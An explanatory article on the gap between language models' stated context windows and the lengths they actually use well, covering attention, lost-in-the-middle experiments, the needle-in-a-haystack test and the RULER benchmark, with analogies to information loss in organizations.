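# Effective and nominal context length in language models, and whether one agent suffers an organization's losses

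## Context windows, effective length and the losses organizations suffer

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its nominal context length is the amount of text its developers say it can take in at once. For the leading models of late 2026, this is about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. The effective context length is the longest context at which the model still does a given task well, and it can be much shorter.

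The difference between nominal and effective context length matters to anyone who wants an AI system to do work that now takes an organization. Hospitals, space agencies and chemical plants employ many experts, but when they fail badly, investigators often trace the failure to something that one person knew and another did not. A single AI with all of the work in one context may avoid such gaps in knowledge or may have the same ones internally, depending on how models process long inputs and on what happens when the work no longer fits in the context.

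### Tokens, context and attention

Models read text in units called tokens. A short word is often one token, while a long word breaks into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that punctuation and spaces can be tokens too, so two documents with the same word count can have different numbers of tokens.

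The context is all the tokens available to a model when it produces its next output. In a chat application, this includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied, web search results, and the part of the answer the model has already written. Once a request ends, the model can no longer access its tokens unless the application stores them and includes them in a later request. An agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, adds to its context with every step.

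The operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens is called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of information is relevant at this point in the text, the key encodes what sort of information a token offers, and the value carries the information itself. The model compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

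$$a_j = \frac{\exp\left(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\left(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j v_j$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the context up to and including the current one, *q* is the current token's query, and *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the key and value of token *j*. The product *q* · *k*ⱼ is large when the query and key match. Dividing it by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each query and key, gives the token's score and keeps scores from growing just because *d* is large. The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive and exaggerates the differences between scores. The weight *a*ⱼ is the share of attention that token *j* receives, and *o* is the output that the model carries forward. The left-hand formula is called the softmax.

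Because the attention weights must add up to 1, giving weight to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose that one token holds what the model needs and scores 7, while every other token scores 0. The useful token gets 52% of the weight among 1,000 others, but only about 0.1% among a million. Long contexts don't have to fail for this reason, because the score can rise too. At a score of 14, the useful token gets 55% of the weight even among a million others. A thousandfold increase in length therefore requires only a doubling of the score, and training may well teach a model to make so sharp a distinction. This solution is harder to apply when the context contains a rival statement, one that gives a different answer to the question. If its tokens match the query as well as the right ones do, they get an equal share of the weight however short the context is.

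This describes a single attention operation. A real model runs many of them in parallel in each of its layers, so the weights in any one operation do not determine whether the final answer is correct. The formula explains why extra text could do harm, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

The same comparison of queries with keys explains why context length is limited. According to Raschka, the number of query-key scores in full attention grows with the square of the length, so going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens roughly quadruples it. The rest of the computation grows more slowly, so the total increases somewhat less than fourfold.

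### What the stated limits are

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window (the usual name for nominal context length) of 1 million tokens for each of its four current Claude models, from the large Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. TrustList, a software directory, lists the same limits in *GPT-6.2 Astra* for the model's November 2026 successor. According to Google's *Long context*, many Gemini models have context windows of 1 million tokens or more.

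Context windows grew very quickly and then more or less stopped growing. The software developer Simon Willison records the sequence on his weblog. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro accepted 30,720 tokens of input, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which reached developers in early 2024, accepted 1,048,576. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had almost the same limit in April 2025. That month Meta announced a window of 10 million tokens for its Llama 4 Scout, but the current flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic remain near 1 million. The nominal length of OpenAI's best models barely changed over a period in which models improved a great deal at mathematics and programming.

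The stated limit can depend on the service as well as the model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives Claude Fable 5 a window of 500,000 tokens in the chat application, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, which is for developers, gives it 1 million. Input and output usually count toward the same limit. In Raschka's example, a model accepts 8,192 tokens and the application reserves 1,500 for the answer, which leaves 6,692 for everything else. When a request is too long, some systems reject it and others drop the oldest tokens, which may include the instructions.

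None of these figures measures how well a model uses the text it accepts. Gartenberg's *What is a long context window?*, Google's explanation from the launch of Gemini 1.5, describes the window as a measure of how many tokens a model can process at once. An engineer can increase that number by changing a setting, without training the model on longer inputs. Even training on long texts doesn't guarantee that the model will use them well. Raschka notes that the model can learn to use relationships between distant parts of a text only if the training data contains such relationships.

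A language model can accept a long text without making good use of it. In 2023, Anthropic tested whether Claude 2.1, which had a window of 200,000 tokens, could answer a question from a single sentence buried in a text of about that length. It scored 27%. Willison reports that the score rose to 98% when Anthropic started the model's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context". The model had access to the buried sentence in both cases. Claude 2.1 is now very old, and newer models may not have this weakness, but the result shows that we can't infer how well a model uses the text in its window from the window's size alone.

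### Effective length depends on the task and the pass mark

A model's effective context length is the longest context at which it still meets a given standard on a given task, and the tester has to choose both. The following invented figures show one model's accuracy on two tasks. In each task, the material needed to answer stays the same while the amount of other text around it grows.

| Context (tokens) | Finding one stated fact | Combining ten scattered facts |
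|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 99% | 95% |
| 32,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 128,000 | 98% | 81% |
| 512,000 | 96% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 93% | 41% |

This model has a nominal length of 1 million tokens. With a pass mark of 85%, its effective length is also 1 million tokens for finding a fact, but only 32,000 for combining ten facts. With a pass mark of 95%, the two effective lengths fall to 512,000 and 8,000. The choice of pass mark is partly a convention. RULER, a widely used benchmark, uses 85.6%, the score of an older model on inputs of 4,000 tokens. That pass mark would be far too low for an agent that runs a chemical plant.

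A sentence such as "this model has an effective context length of 128,000 tokens" is incomplete unless it names the task. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" alongside Gemini's million-token window. That may be accurate, but a customer can infer little from it about whether the model can reconcile the clauses of forty contracts. Finding a hidden fact is one of several abilities that need separate tests. Raschka lists others, including combining distant passages, obeying an early instruction after a lot of intervening text, and dealing with passages that conflict.

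Real models show this unevenness. In June 2025 Willison described AbsenceBench, a test by Harvey Yiyun Fu and colleagues in which a model receives a document and a copy with parts removed, and must identify what is missing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, scored 95.4% when the document was a list of numbers, 87.3% when it was poetry and 30.9% when it was a set of changes to computer code. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is part of the reason, because it matches queries to keys and a missing sentence has no key. They offer this as a first hypothesis, and it cannot be the full explanation, since the same mechanism did so well on the numbers. Models have also changed since then. But noticing that an expected report never arrived is a large part of running anything dangerous, and a test of finding facts does not measure that ability.

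Some users have estimated the context length at which models start to struggle. In January 2025 Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding tool aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused by more than about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens of code. In June 2025 a commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that Gemini 2.5 started having trouble at around 100,000 tokens, and coined the name "context rot" for the problem. Willison quotes both. The term now means the fall in a model's performance as its context grows. Both estimates are impressions from daily work with models that newer ones have replaced, and neither separates two possible causes, the length of the context and the dead ends and distractions that accumulate in it.

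### Attention loss and handoff loss

Two common methods keep a context short. Retrieval-augmented memory stores material outside the context and fetches selected pieces when the model needs them. Compaction replaces an agent's history with a summary so that the agent can continue in a fresh context. The Hacker News commenter did compaction by hand, regularly feeding summaries to a new instance of the model. Either method can leave out something important, and Raschka advises developers to test the retriever or summarizer separately.

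Organizations face the same choice, and they lose information in two corresponding ways. The first is attention loss, which is failing to use available information because there is too much other information alongside it. For example, a plant manager reading quickly through 300 overnight reports might miss the one that mentions a corroded valve. The second is handoff loss, the drop in performance caused by continuing from a summary instead of the full record. An operator who has listened to a pump for twelve hours and has five minutes to brief the next shift might cover the output figures but omit the odd noise. A handoff here means any point where work continues from a summary, whether or not a different person or agent takes over. Hospitals and industrial control rooms have studied their handoffs for decades.

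Official accounts of disasters include losses of this kind. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that the booster's manufacturer had at first advised in writing against launching in such cold.

Some people expect a single AI to do better than an organization, for two reasons. An agent that has read every memo, test result and sensor log doesn't need to be briefed, and it has no superior to placate or department to protect. The limits of context windows don't affect the second advantage, which could be considerable because people often leave things out of a briefing for reasons unrelated to its length. The first advantage depends partly on the agent being able to use whatever is in its context, so that its effective length for the task matches its nominal length. If it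 can't, it is in the same position as the plant manager with the 300 reports.

The other assumption is that the work fits in the context window. A million tokens is a lot for one reader, but an organization can produce that much in days. If 200 engineers each write 1,000 words a day, they produce about 267,000 tokens daily and would fill the 922,000 tokens of input that GPT-6.2 Astra accepts before the end of the fourth day. Single agents already work on tasks that exceed their windows. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks and uses its own notes to improve its work. An agent like this with a 1-million-token window cannot have the whole task in view at once. Where it works from its notes instead of the full record, the notes serve as a handover from its earlier work to its later work.

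The two losses also trade off against each other, as the invented table shows. Suppose the task is to combine ten facts, a summary of 8,000 tokens preserves all ten in 80% of cases, and the model fails whenever one is missing. The model scores 95% at 8,000 tokens, so working from the summary it scores 80% of that, or 76%. Reading the full record instead would score 90% if the record is 32,000 tokens long, which is 14 points better than the summary, but only 62% if it is 512,000 tokens long, which is 14 points worse. The 80% is the most doubtful number here, because an agent, like an operator at the end of a shift, writes the summary before knowing which details the rest of the work will need.

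## The lost-in-the-middle experiment

An agent that keeps its full record avoids handoff loss, but it still has to use the right detail wherever it lies in that record. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, measured how well language models of the time could do this. Most did best when the evidence was at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in between, so a graph of accuracy against position looked like a U. The models and their scores are long obsolete, but researchers still use the design and disagree about what causes the U shape.

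### One useful document among twenty

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer in a known paragraph of Wikipedia. For each question they built a context from that paragraph and 9, 19 or 29 other Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens. The other passages were the ones a search system ranked most relevant among those without the answer, so they tended to be on the right subject. The question came after the passages. The researchers moved the paragraph with the answer to different places in the list. A model that used every part of its context equally well would have scored the same at every position.

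They also tested each model with no documents, so that it had to rely on what it had learned in training, and with only the right document. These are the accuracies for 20 documents:

| Model | No documents | Only the right one | 1st of 20 | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
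| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo had the deepest U-shaped accuracy curve. It scored 53.8% with the useful document in tenth place, slightly worse than with no documents. LongChat-13B's accuracy mostly fell as the document moved away from the start. Accuracy varied by less than 5 points for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct.

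For those two models, adding other documents reduced accuracy more than changing the right document's position did. Claude-1.3 scored 76.1% with only the right document, but at most 60.1% across the five positions when 19 others were added. MPT-30B-Instruct lost about 26 points in the same comparison.

These contexts were short, at about 2,900 tokens for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. A larger window didn't help. With 20 documents, the versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo with 4,000-token and 16,000-token windows scored within 0.3 points of each other at every position. Adding documents lowered scores most when the useful document was away from the ends of the context. When the number of documents rose from 10 to 30, the larger version's score fell from 76.9% to 73.4% with the useful document first, while its lowest score across positions fell from 61.0% to 50.5%.

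Liu and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the U-shaped curve. Models might have learned that search results come in order of relevance, so they shuffled the documents without the answer and told the models that the order was random. The curve kept its U shape. It did so again when they replaced those documents with random Wikipedia passages, although accuracy rose. GPT-4, which they tested on 500 of the questions, scored higher than the other models but also had a U-shaped curve.

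Their second task used random strings instead of ordinary language. The model was given a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of strings and had to return the string paired with a given key. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length. With 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens, the longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the matching pair was in the worst position. Its score rose to 100% when the researchers put the key before the list as well as after it. Such a model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so a key that appears only at the end cannot affect how the model processes the list. Putting the question both before and after the documents made little difference in the document task.

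### What became of the U-shaped curve

Later attempts to find the U gave mixed results. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) noted that the studies that found it had mostly used contexts under 6,000 tokens, while one that used about 100,000 had not found it. They suggested that the effect depends on how full the window is. They tested this on six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, filling between 6% and 100% of each window. At the start, middle or end of the filler, they placed a short passage with facts such as "Julie is younger than Julian" and "Samantha is younger than Julie". They then asked one question about a stated fact and another that required an inference, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julian.

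The U appeared in contexts that filled up to about half of the window. In fuller contexts, accuracy on early text fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy on late text held up, so models did better the closer the evidence was to the end. Position affected the inferences mainly by making the facts easier or harder to find. When a model answered the question about the stated fact correctly, its accuracy on the inference depended much less on position. In the tests in *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long inputs, models likewise generally did best with the most recent text at up to 128,000 tokens, and often did better with the middle than with the start.

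The half-window rule doesn't fit GPT-3.5-Turbo, though. Liu and colleagues' 20 documents filled roughly 70% of the model's smaller window and less than 20% of its larger one, yet the curves were the same, with accuracy by far the highest at the first position. Perhaps OpenAI was running the same network with two different limits. If so, the stated window was the wrong measure, and the length of the model's training texts may matter more. Veseli and colleagues themselves suggest that the U-shaped curve may come from training mostly on short sequences.

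Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document design with eight newer models, using 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, compared with 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. Most of the curves were still U-shaped, but shallow, and those of DeepSeek's models became flatter when the models reasoned at length before answering. The gaps were somewhat larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

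Part of this improvement may come from an easier test. Li and colleagues picked the 19 other documents at random, whereas Liu and colleagues used the most relevant ones they could find. The easier test can't explain all of the improvement, because the older models showed a U-shaped curve with random documents too. The remaining gaps are hard to distinguish from noise. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and the best of five scores will usually be a little higher than the worst even if position makes no difference.

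Structured facts seem to be easier still. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of up to 7,000 invented drug measurements, each with a unique combination of drug, target and test, and asked for particular values. The full list took up 97.5% of the model's 200,000-token window. The model answered every question correctly in four of five runs, and in the other it scored 97% at two intermediate sizes and 100% at the rest. Zahn and Chana report no lost-in-the-middle effect, and scores this high leave almost no room for one. They tested at most 30 questions per size in each run, so they could have missed a rare failure. GPT-4o, an older model, scored zero with 3,000 facts.

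Zahn and Chana suggest that their result differs from the 2023 one because a query with a unique identifier has one exact match, while a question about a topic may partly match many passages. That seems right, and Claude-1.3's near-perfect scores on exact lookup of random strings in 2023 support it.

It would be too quick to conclude that position no longer matters. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the question instead of the evidence. They put a school mathematics problem either at the end of a context or in the middle, and filled the rest with solved problems, unanswered problems or unrelated prose. With 8,000 tokens of context and unanswered problems as filler, these were the scores of the four newest models they tested:

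| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% |

Each score comes from only 50 problems, but the drops are far too large to be chance. All of these models except GLM-5.1 reasoned before answering, so reasoning does not reliably prevent such drops. Solved problems lowered scores much less. Even with 64,000 tokens of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 4 points and GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 lost none, although MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32.

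DeepSeek-V4 therefore has almost no position effect in one study and a large one in the other, probably because the tasks differ in what the model has to find. In Li and colleagues' test, the model is given the question and looks for evidence, while in Zhang and colleagues' test it must also identify which of many similar problems to solve. Among the five older models Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to another problem in the context. Solving the wrong problem may be more of a worry for an agent with an organization's whole record in its context, because such a record is full of requests, many of them old or meant for somebody else.

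### Why position matters

One explanation starts with causal masking, the rule that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In a single layer of attention, this gives the last token equal access to every token. But models stack many layers. After the first layer, the second token contains some information from the first, and the third contains information from both. When a later layer draws on the second or third token, it also picks up information from the first indirectly. Early tokens therefore have more indirect routes to the end of the context than late ones do.

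A second feature pulls the other way. Models have residual connections, which means that each layer adds its result to what a token already carried instead of replacing it. The last token thus keeps some of its own information at every layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put the two together:

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}, \qquad P = R^{(T)} R^{(T-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}$$

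Here *A*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the grid of attention weights in layer *t* of *T* layers, with one row for each token. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged. The number λₜ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of attention relative to the residual connection. The last row of *P* gives each input token's share of influence on the model's next output.

A context of three tokens is enough to show the effect. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. The shares of the first, second and third tokens are then:

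| Layers | Attention only (λ = 1) | Half attention, half residual (λ = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, under mild conditions, with causal masking and attention only, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, while the shares of all other tokens shrink exponentially. With the residual connection, two layers are enough to produce a U-shaped curve.

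The other structural explanation concerns position encodings, which give a model information about word order. Some favor nearby tokens. ALiBi, which MPT-30B-Instruct uses, does this by subtracting a penalty from each query-key score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. If the penalty is 0.01 per token, a token 500 places back loses 5 from its score, which cuts its weight relative to the newest token by a factor of about 150. Another common method, rotary encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so how well they match depends on the distance between them. Wu and colleagues show that this also tends to favor nearby tokens within a layer, and that the pull toward early tokens from stacked layers works against it.

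Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their theory on ten models and several collections of text. They measured λ in each layer, because a fixed value of one half would make the first token dominate in a network with dozens of layers. The average distance between the predicted and measured influence of each position was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, against 0.62 with attention only. Most of the texts were only 256 tokens long, and they leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) offers some evidence for that link. It traces much of the position effect in a lookup task with 50 pairs to uneven attention weights.

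The third explanation, which Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) propose in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, is that the U is an adaptation to what a model had to recall during training. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list, in any order, tended to start from the beginning, while those that had to recall only the last few items did best at the end. Two versions of GPT-2 trained on both tasks developed a U. A larger Llama model recalled nearly everything, though it tended to begin from either end of the list. People recalling lists show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the serial-position effect.

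Several results help to separate these explanations:

- **Untrained networks.** Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a U-shaped pattern of influence for a network before any training and without position encodings. Causal masking and residual connections are therefore enough to produce a U in influence.
- **Networks that read in both directions.** Salvatore and colleagues gave the whole-list task to T5, whose encoder lets each input token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. It had no advantage for early items. A recurrent network, which processes items in order but works quite differently from a transformer, had a strong one.
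- **Unfamiliar lengths.** Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, which also reads its input in both directions. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position in contexts no longer than those it had trained on, but a U appeared in longer ones. Causal masking of the input can't explain that.
- **Different training on the same task.** For *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), researchers trained the model Mistral-7B further on questions whose answers could lie anywhere in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This greatly reduced the loss in the middle.

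This evidence suggests that the architecture biases a model toward the beginning and end of its context, and that training determines how much of that bias remains. Huan and Yuan (2026) state in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that they do not prove that masking and residual connections always produce the effect, and they list extra conditions it needs. The small gaps in Li and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary progress in training has removed most of the problem for simple questions.

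### Moving the text or correcting the attention

If a model uses the end of its context best, the obvious remedy is to put the important text there. Zhang and colleagues tried this with mathematics problems, leaving each problem in the middle and adding a copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four older models they retested still fell short, by 10 and 12 points. Repeating a question is easy because the user knows what it is, but it's harder to know which piece of evidence to move.

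Attention sorting uses the model itself to find the useful documents. The model starts to answer, and a program measures how much attention each document receives. The program then sorts the documents so that those with the most attention come last, and the model answers again. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this method on two old Llama-2 models, with contexts of about 28,000 tokens and one useful document in each. An automated research system ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper.

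They also tested a form of calibration. A document may get little attention because it's irrelevant or because it's in a bad place, and sorting by raw attention can't distinguish these cases. Since nearly all the documents are irrelevant, the attention they get is roughly what each position receives by default. The program can subtract that amount, or divide by it, before sorting.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
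|---|---|---|
| Original order | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort with calibration | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

A single sort nearly solved the problem for the first model, leaving little room for calibration to help. For the second, which strongly favored late text, calibration closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. Even that figure may be too high, because the system chose its settings on the same questions used to report the result. Repeated sorting clearly does more than correct for position, but the experiments don't show what else it does.

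The benefit may be smaller in practice. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) cites evidence that position has only a marginal effect in realistic retrieval systems, where it affects distracting passages as well as useful ones. Sorting also takes time, since five sorts require five rounds of reading and answering. Sorting is suitable only when the order of the documents doesn't matter. A program can safely shuffle search results, but an agent reading a chemical plant's log needs to know whether the valve closed before or after the pressure rose.

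## The needle-in-a-haystack test and RULER

Experiments on position usually move the evidence within a context of fixed length, but measuring a model's effective context length requires changing the length too. The needle-in-a-haystack test changes both, and it became the usual way for developers to show that a long context window works. Models soon passed it at lengths where they failed harder tasks. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built a broader benchmark and used it to calculate an effective length for each model, though the result depends heavily on the pass mark.

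### One sentence among the essays

Greg Kamradt released the test, *Needle In A Haystack*, in November 2023 as a program that anyone could run. It fills the context with essays by the investor Paul Graham and inserts one unrelated sentence, the needle. The needle is a recommendation to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day, according to *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The program then asks the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. It repeats the test with the needle at different depths and with different amounts of text, which produces a grid of scores.

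Kamradt's charts, *LLM Context Length Testing*, cover GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. He tested GPT-4 at 15 needle depths and 15 context lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. In long contexts, it began to miss needles placed between 10% and 50% of the way down. He ran the longer contexts only twice, so the GPT-4 grid shows roughly where the failures were but not how often they would recur. He tested Claude 2.1 at 35 depths and 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell steadily as the context grew.

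Some of these failures probably came more from the prompt than from the context length. Claude 2.1 did far better once Anthropic supplied the first words of its answer. Hsieh and colleagues also supplied the first words, and they used a plainer needle that gave a "special magic number" for some word. With this setup, the same version of GPT-4 scored 100% at every length tested up to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples at each length.

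By 2024 even weak models could pass the needle-in-a-haystack test. LWM, a small model with a 1-million-token window, scored 100% on it at every length up to 128,000 tokens. But its score across all of RULER's tasks fell from 82.3% at 4,000 tokens to 65.0% at 128,000.

A model can pass the needle test and still use long contexts badly, for several reasons. The test requires the model to retrieve only one fact, and LangChain's *multi needle in a haystack* found that performance fell as models had to retrieve more. The question also shares words with the needle, so the test mostly measures direct word matching, which attention is well suited to, according to Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications. A later benchmark, NoLiMa, removes the shared words. The needle is also easy to spot because it is a sentence about sandwiches in an essay about something else, and no nearby sentence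 recommends a different park.

The question also specifies what the model should look for. The plant manager with 300 overnight reports has no such help, and the hard part is realizing that there is something to find. If somebody asked which report mentioned a corroded valve, the manager could find it with a keyword search.

### RULER's 13 tasks

Hsieh and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, kept the needle test as one task and added 12 others. A program generates the examples, so the researchers can make them any length. The tasks fall into four groups:

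| Group | Task | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Passkey | Find a number hidden in a few endlessly repeated sentences |
| Retrieval | Standard needle | Find a number hidden in essays |
| Retrieval | Long string | Find a 32-digit string hidden in essays |
| Retrieval | Four keys | Find one number when three similar needles are present |
| Retrieval | All needles | Find one number in a context made entirely of needles |
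| Retrieval | All needles, long strings | Do the same with 32-digit strings as keys and values |
| Retrieval | Four values | Find all four numbers given for the same word |
| Retrieval | Four questions | Find the numbers for four different words |
| Tracing | Variable tracking | Follow statements such as "X2 = X1" and list all five variables with a given value |
| Aggregation | Common words | Name the 10 words that appear 30 times each, when the others appear 3 times |
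| Aggregation | Frequent words | Name the three most frequent made-up words |
| Question answering | SQuAD | Answer a question from one paragraph among many |
| Question answering | HotpotQA | Answer a question that requires combining paragraphs |

The researchers wanted to see how performance changed with length, so they chose tasks that most models handled fairly well at 4,000 tokens. They tested 17 models at up to six lengths, doubling from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples of each task at each length. A program checked whether the expected words or numbers appeared in the answer.

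The added tasks revealed differences between models that the needle test could not. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4 scored 100% on the passkey and standard needle tasks but averaged 84.8% over all eight retrieval tasks, so the other six averaged about 80%.

Hsieh and colleagues also examined the mistakes of Yi-34B, which has a 200,000-token window and had perfect scores on the two simplest tasks. When the context consisted entirely of needles, its accuracy fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens. It often returned a value near the correct one in the text, which suggests that it located the right area but not the exact line. Its accuracy fell by about 15 points when it had to return eight numbers instead of one. In long contexts, its question-answering accuracy approached its score with no documents.

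The oddest failure was in the common-words task, where the prompt starts with a solved example. At 128,000 tokens, Yi-34B copied more than 80% of its output from that example, which it never did with short inputs. An agent that made this mistake at work might hand in last month's inspection results as this month's, and the results would look plausible.

### From scores to an effective length

To get one score for each length, Hsieh and colleagues average the 13 tasks. They set the pass mark at 85.6%, which they give as the score of Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, at 4,000 tokens. A model's effective length is the longest tested length at which its average exceeds that mark:

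$$S(n) = \frac{1}{13}\sum_{t=1}^{13} s_t(n), \qquad L_{\text{eff}} = \max\{\,n : S(n) > 85.6\%\,\}$$

Here *s*ₜ(*n*) is the model's accuracy on task *t* with *n* tokens of context. These are GPT-4's scores by group:

| Group | Tasks | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | 99.9% | 98.3% | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Tracing | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Aggregation | 2 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 90.1% | 79.7% |
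| Question answering | 2 | 79.0% | 68.0% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Average of all tasks | 13 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 81.2% |

The average at 64,000 tokens is (8 × 90.9 + 100 + 2 × 90.1 + 2 × 61.6) / 13, or 87.0%, which passes. At 128,000 tokens the same calculation gives 81.2%, which fails. GPT-4's effective length is therefore 64,000 tokens, half its nominal length.

The 64,000-token figure is only the last length tested before GPT-4 failed. If its score fell in a straight line between 64,000 tokens and the next length tested, 128,000, it would cross the pass mark at about 79,000. GPT-4 still gets four answers in five right at 128,000 tokens, which may be good enough for a first search through old emails.

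All 17 models had stated windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and 10 of them passed at that length. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at every length tested. It scored 94.4% at 128,000 tokens, a length far below its 1-million-token window. None of the other 16 passed at its full stated length.

### What the pass mark changes

RULER's pass mark is a convention, and other choices give quite different effective lengths:

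| Model | 80% | 85.6% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | At least 128,000 | At least 128,000 | At least 128,000 | 64,000 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| Qwen2-72B | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| GLM4-9B | At least 128,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 | Under 4,000 |

GPT-4's effective length varies by a factor of eight depending on the pass mark, and the order of the models changes too. GLM4-9B ranks above Qwen2-72B with a pass mark of 85.6% but below it with 90%, because GLM4-9B's scores start lower and fall more slowly as the input gets longer.

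A small error in the pass mark could change a model's effective length. Hsieh and colleagues list group scores of 96.9%, 89.7%, 84.8% and 49.7% for Llama-2-7B. Weighted by the number of tasks in each group, these average 87.2%, not the published 85.6%, though the same calculation reproduces the published averages for GPT-4. With a pass mark of 87.2%, GPT-4 would narrowly fail at 64,000 tokens and its effective length would drop to 32,000.

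Hsieh and colleagues also calculate an effective length for each group of tasks, using Llama-2-7B's score on that group at 4,000 tokens as the pass mark. By this measure, GPT-4 fails retrieval at 64,000 tokens with 90.9%, because Llama-2-7B scored 96.9%, but passes question answering at 128,000 tokens with 59.0%, because Llama-2-7B scored only 49.7%. The 128,000-token figure would badly mislead a user who needed reliable answers.

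A fixed pass mark also mixes up how good a model is with how much its score falls as the context gets longer. LWM never passes, even at 4,000 tokens, but at 128,000 it keeps 79% of its 4,000-token score. Qwen2-72B has an effective length of 32,000 but keeps only 55%. A developer choosing between models probably wants the fixed pass mark, because it rules out models that do poorly at every length. For studying the effect of length, the drop from a model's own short-context score is more informative.

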